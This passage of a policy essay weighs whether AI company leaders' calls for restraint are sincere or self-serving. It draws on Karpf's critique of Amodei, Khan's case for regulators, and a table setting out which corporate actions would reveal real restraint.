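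Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling shares. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them when they get in its way. He prefers government enforcement, and cites an argument by Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

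The record gives Karpf some support. Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause, and it calls its new limits experiments.

On paper, though, the two men agree on more than Karpf's title suggests. Two months after Karpf wrote, Amodei said no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because one defector could endanger the public. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also leaves the major decisions to democratic processes.

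AI companies may end up writing the details of the laws that govern them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI's blueprint came out the same week Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. A busy legislator may well borrow from whatever text is ready, and the companies have more people to write it than anyone else does.

If lawmakers shut the companies out, they could require the wrong tests, because only the companies know in detail how they train their models and what has gone wrong. The government could instead compel the companies to share the evidence, and could hire enough experts of its own to judge it. Cohen similarly asks for "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Karpf seems right that company heads shouldn't set the pace, but that isn't a reason for Congress to reject a good rule that one of them suggested.

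### What would show that the restraint is sincere?

Some actions would hurt a company that was only protecting its position. The table shows which of the companies' actions up to early December 2026 fit that description.

| Conduct | More likely if restraint is sincere | More likely if it is self-interest | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which rules to support | Backing limits that fall hardest on the leader | Backing rules that mostly burden challengers | Anthropic backs a legal wait at least four times as long as its own, and also testing that it already does |
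| Dealing with evaluators | Giving up the power to remove them or hide their evidence | Keeping both powers | Anthropic wants a legal mandate, but it redacted most of METR's best evidence |
| Spending on politics | Funding candidates who favor binding rules | Endorsing pacing while funding its opponents | Anthropic funded supporters of regulation; Brockman signed the accord and funded a group that opposes strict state laws |
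| Facing a rival's launch | Keeping to a delay that costs it the lead | Ending the delay early | Untested |

Brockman gave his own money, and someone can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones. His response to a strong national bill, once Congress has one to vote on, would test whether he does.

The question in the last row may soon be answered. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay beyond January if its security and alignment work needs more time. If a competitor releases a much better model before then, Amodei will have to decide whether the work is finished while his shareholders watch the share price. They can't outvote him, but they can sell their shares.
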